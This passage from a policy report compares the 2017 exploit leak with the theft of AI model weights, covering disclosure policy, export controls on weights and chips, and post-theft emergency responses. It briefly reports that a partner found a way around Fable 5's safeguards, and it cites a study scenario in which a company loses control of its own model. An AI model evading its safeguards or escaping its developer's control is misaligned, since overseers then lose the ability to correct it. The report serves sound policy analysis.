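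The lesson therefore misleads about attacks but is more useful for finding the file. A secret phrase of the kind Banerjee suggested would identify a copy offered online, but only if the developer had trained it into the model before the theft.

### Weigh secrecy against disclosure

The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell a vendor about a flaw that one of its agencies has found or bought. The White House published the current rules in November 2017, seven months after the leak. The agency notifies a secretariat run by the NSA, and other agencies have five working days to say whether they have an interest. The interested agencies consider how many people use the product, how likely someone else is to find the flaw, how much damage an attacker could do with it, and how much intelligence the government would lose by disclosing it. They try to agree,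 and vote if they can't. If they keep the flaw secret, they reconsider each year.

In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that had gone through its earlier review. It didn't say whether it had used any of them before disclosing them.

These questions also apply to weights, especially how likely others are to have the same thing. If free models are only months behind, keeping a model closed delays others by only those months. But the answers favor a different default. Telling a vendor about a flaw leads to a repair, so disclosure is a good default, and officials who wrongly choose secrecy can change their minds the next year. Publishing weights repairs nothing and the developer can't undo it, so a developer that is unsure has more to gain by waiting.

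The process fits a developer's knowledge better than it fits the weights. A developer can use it to decide which of the flaws its model has found to disclose first, and how much to tell officials about the model's abilities. The hardest decision would come after a theft, because an announcement would warn possible targets but also tell criminals that there was a file to look for. The NSA warned Microsoft privately, and a developer could do the same with government agencies, large software vendors and cloud companies, so the lesson holds in part.

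### Control exports

In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 41 states then coordinated export controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses, added "intrusion software" to its control lists. The member states wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments. They defined intrusion software as software designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and that also either takes or changes data or makes a program run someone else's instructions.

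The controls covered the systems for creating, delivering or controlling intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. Member states hoped this would spare researchers, but many researchers thought it restricted them instead, because explaining to a foreign vendor exactly how an exploit worked might count as exporting the technology for developing one.

The United States proposed its version of the Wassenaar export controls in May 2015, with a presumption that officials would refuse licences for products with zero-day capabilities. Google objected that it would need thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of licences to do its ordinary security work. A researcher could have needed a licence to report a bug, and a company could have needed one to discuss a bug with its own foreign staff. The Commerce Department dropped the draft and went back to negotiate.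 In 2017 the Wassenaar states exempted reports of vulnerabilities and responses to attacks, and a narrower American rule took effect in 2022.

The American control on weights came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, mainly to control chips. It required a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), the requirement applied worldwide, officials would deny all applications by default, and the rule also covered certain closed models that companies produced abroad. According to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, it would have been the first export control on model weights.

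| | Intrusion software (2013) | Closed model weights (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| What it controlled | Systems for creating, delivering or controlling intrusion software, and technology for developing it | Weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| Who imposed it | 41 states, each through its own laws | The United States, with worldwide reach |
| Published material | Exempt | Exempt |
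| People it affected | Many researchers and companies that exchange code every day | A few large developers |
| Outcome | New exemptions in 2017 | The government announced its withdrawal before companies had to comply |

The researchers' strongest objection doesn't apply to weights, because reporting a flaw in a model doesn't require sending anyone the weights, and only a few companies train frontier models. Those companies would hardly have needed licences for their day-to-day security work, but foreign employees and data centres abroad would have been harder to deal with.

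A more important weakness of both controls here is that thieves don't apply for licences. The Shadow Brokers didn't, and Peter Williams was convicted of stealing trade secrets, which is a crime regardless of export rules. Both controls also exempt published material, so they stop applying to a file once it is public.

Extending controls to models that developers publish on purpose would revive something like the researchers' complaint. Just Security argues that developers would have to check who their users are, which would destroy open access while doing little about foreign risks or misuse at home. A Lawfare essay makes a broader criticism, calling it a fallacy that the United States can stay ahead by denying its best models to rivals.

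An export control on weights could still help before a theft. The Cipher Brief's article says the January 2025 rules would have made companies secure models they stored or trained overseas, which might have left fewer poorly guarded copies. But the lesson misleads when applied to weights that have already been stolen.

### The rules on weights in December 2026

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to comply, according to *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. The text stayed in the regulations, but the department told officials not to enforce it (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule*). The rule formally ended only when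 a new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The new rule removed the control on weights (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

As of December 2026, no American export rule specifically requires a licence for model weights, but the government can still act against particular models, as it did in June. Its order to Anthropic came after a trusted partner, which CNN learned was Amazon, reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced*, reports that Anthropic called the methods simple and said they also worked on other public models.

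The department lifted the order on 30 June. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to a letter seen by Reuters and quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* adds that the department reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement.

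Other laws require developers to guard their weights. The European Union's AI Act has required companies with the most capable general-purpose models to maintain adequate cybersecurity since August 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, in which companies promise to report a serious breach, including the copying of weights, within about five days. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights, but they must report a theft to the state only if it leads to death or injury.

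Any future American licensing law may also face a challenge on free speech grounds. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends building the constitutional protections for speech into any licensing system.

### What the history of exploits leaves out

Hardware played little part in the 2017 leak, but governments can use it to limit what a thief can do with stolen weights. The November rule applies to chips and to renting computing power. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around restrictions on chip shipments.

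A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. BIS set the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance, its measure of computing power. An H200 scores 15,824, so the limit equals about 758 H200s, enough to run 47 copies of Kimi K3 at 16 chips each.

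So the rule, like the earlier chip controls, would mainly hamper large operations. It might also help investigators, because suppliers must obtain information about a data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre won't provide it, the law presumes that the supplier knew of a violation.

The rule may not last in its present form. For years BIS advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, and it supported a bill that would give it authority over remote access. Congress has not passed the bill, so WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), doubts whether BIS has the power to impose all of the rule.

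Developers of closed models can also cut off access, fix a problem and restore service, as long as nobody else has the weights. The owner of a leaked exploit can't withdraw every copy to do the same. After the June order, Anthropic shut out every customer because it couldn't verify nationalities in real time, Khawam writes. The shutdown was hard on customers who had done nothing wrong. Anthropic restored access 19 days after the order, and a source told The AZB that the company had by then added a safeguard against the reported technique.

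The third omission is the developer's head start. The NSA's warning gave the public only a month to prepare, but a developer can use its model to find and fix flaws before outsiders have it, as one developer did with its partners in Project Glasswing. How much this helps depends on how much gets repaired in that time.

### Which parts of an emergency plan would survive a theft

*AI Emergency Preparedness*, a 2024 study by Akash Wasil and colleagues, describes a hypothetical theft of model weights. An American developer builds a model that speeds up the developer's AI research about tenfold, then decides to pause until it has better safeguards. American intelligence has seen signs that foreign states know about the model. During the pause, a foreign state steals the weights, probably with an insider's help, and uses them to build even more powerful systems.

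The study's plan for this emergency covers detecting and preventing the theft but has no section on responding to it. Wasil and colleagues explain that the government has few options after a theft because nobody can "unrelease" the weights. The only response they name is international coordination with everyone who holds them.

They do give steps for the first 48 hours of a different emergency, in which a company is losing control of its own model. The government would halt the model's development, secure the weights and call a meeting of AI and national security experts. After a theft, the meeting would still be useful, but the halt would stop only the victim's development, and the government could not secure the stolen copy.

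The table covers the study's main measures, including its general recommendations. The assessment in the right-hand column is based on how exploits and models have spread, and does not come from the study.

| Measure | What it could do after a theft |
|---|---|
| Lock down the data centre that holds the weights | Shut out an intruder who is still inside, and protect the next model |
| Disrupt the attacker's own operations | Work while the thief has few copies and the government knows where they are |
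| Negotiate with the suspected thief, or with all holders | Work with one or two states, but not once the file is public |
| Interview employees, staff a hotline and place inspectors in companies | Reveal that a theft happened and which model the thief took |
| Write plans, hold drills and assign duties to agencies | Save time, if the government did this beforehand |
| Move dangerous research into a secure national laboratory | Protect later models only |
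| Treat attempted theft as a threat to national security | Deter the next thief, if the government can tell who was responsible |

The most routine measures keep most of their value. Wasil and colleagues point out that an official who receives a worrying report may not know whom to tell, and that a senior official may not understand why it matters. Those delays would do more harm after a theft than before one, because the thief would already be at work.

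Disrupting the attacker is the most tempting of the other responses because it seems like a way to get the weights back. It has the best chance of working in the first hours, when the file may be on a single server that the thief has rented or hacked. But the developer would have to notice the copying almost at once, and a state's agents would presumably move the file to their own network quickly. The government would also have to be sure it was attacking the right computers.

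The history of exploits suggests two further steps that the study doesn't discuss. The developer could tell vendors about the flaws its model has already found, starting with those in the most widely used products. It could also give many more defenders access to the stolen model. Developers withhold a model to keep it from attackers, and that reason is weaker once a hostile state has the model, although other attackers still lack it.

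If criminals got hold of the weights and sold access, police could take the service down, but its operators could restart it because they would still have the weights. This happened with some of the services targeted by Operation Endgame, a joint police campaign against services that criminals use to spread malware. Uren reports that police disrupted one of them, Bumblebee, in May 2024, and that it was back by October. Another, SystemBC, returned within three months. But Uren also cites the security company Proofpoint, which found that such raids forced criminals to spend time and money rebuilding and made them more suspicious of each other. A stolen model needs many expensive chips, so losing its servers should cost its operators more than the raid cost Bumblebee's operators.
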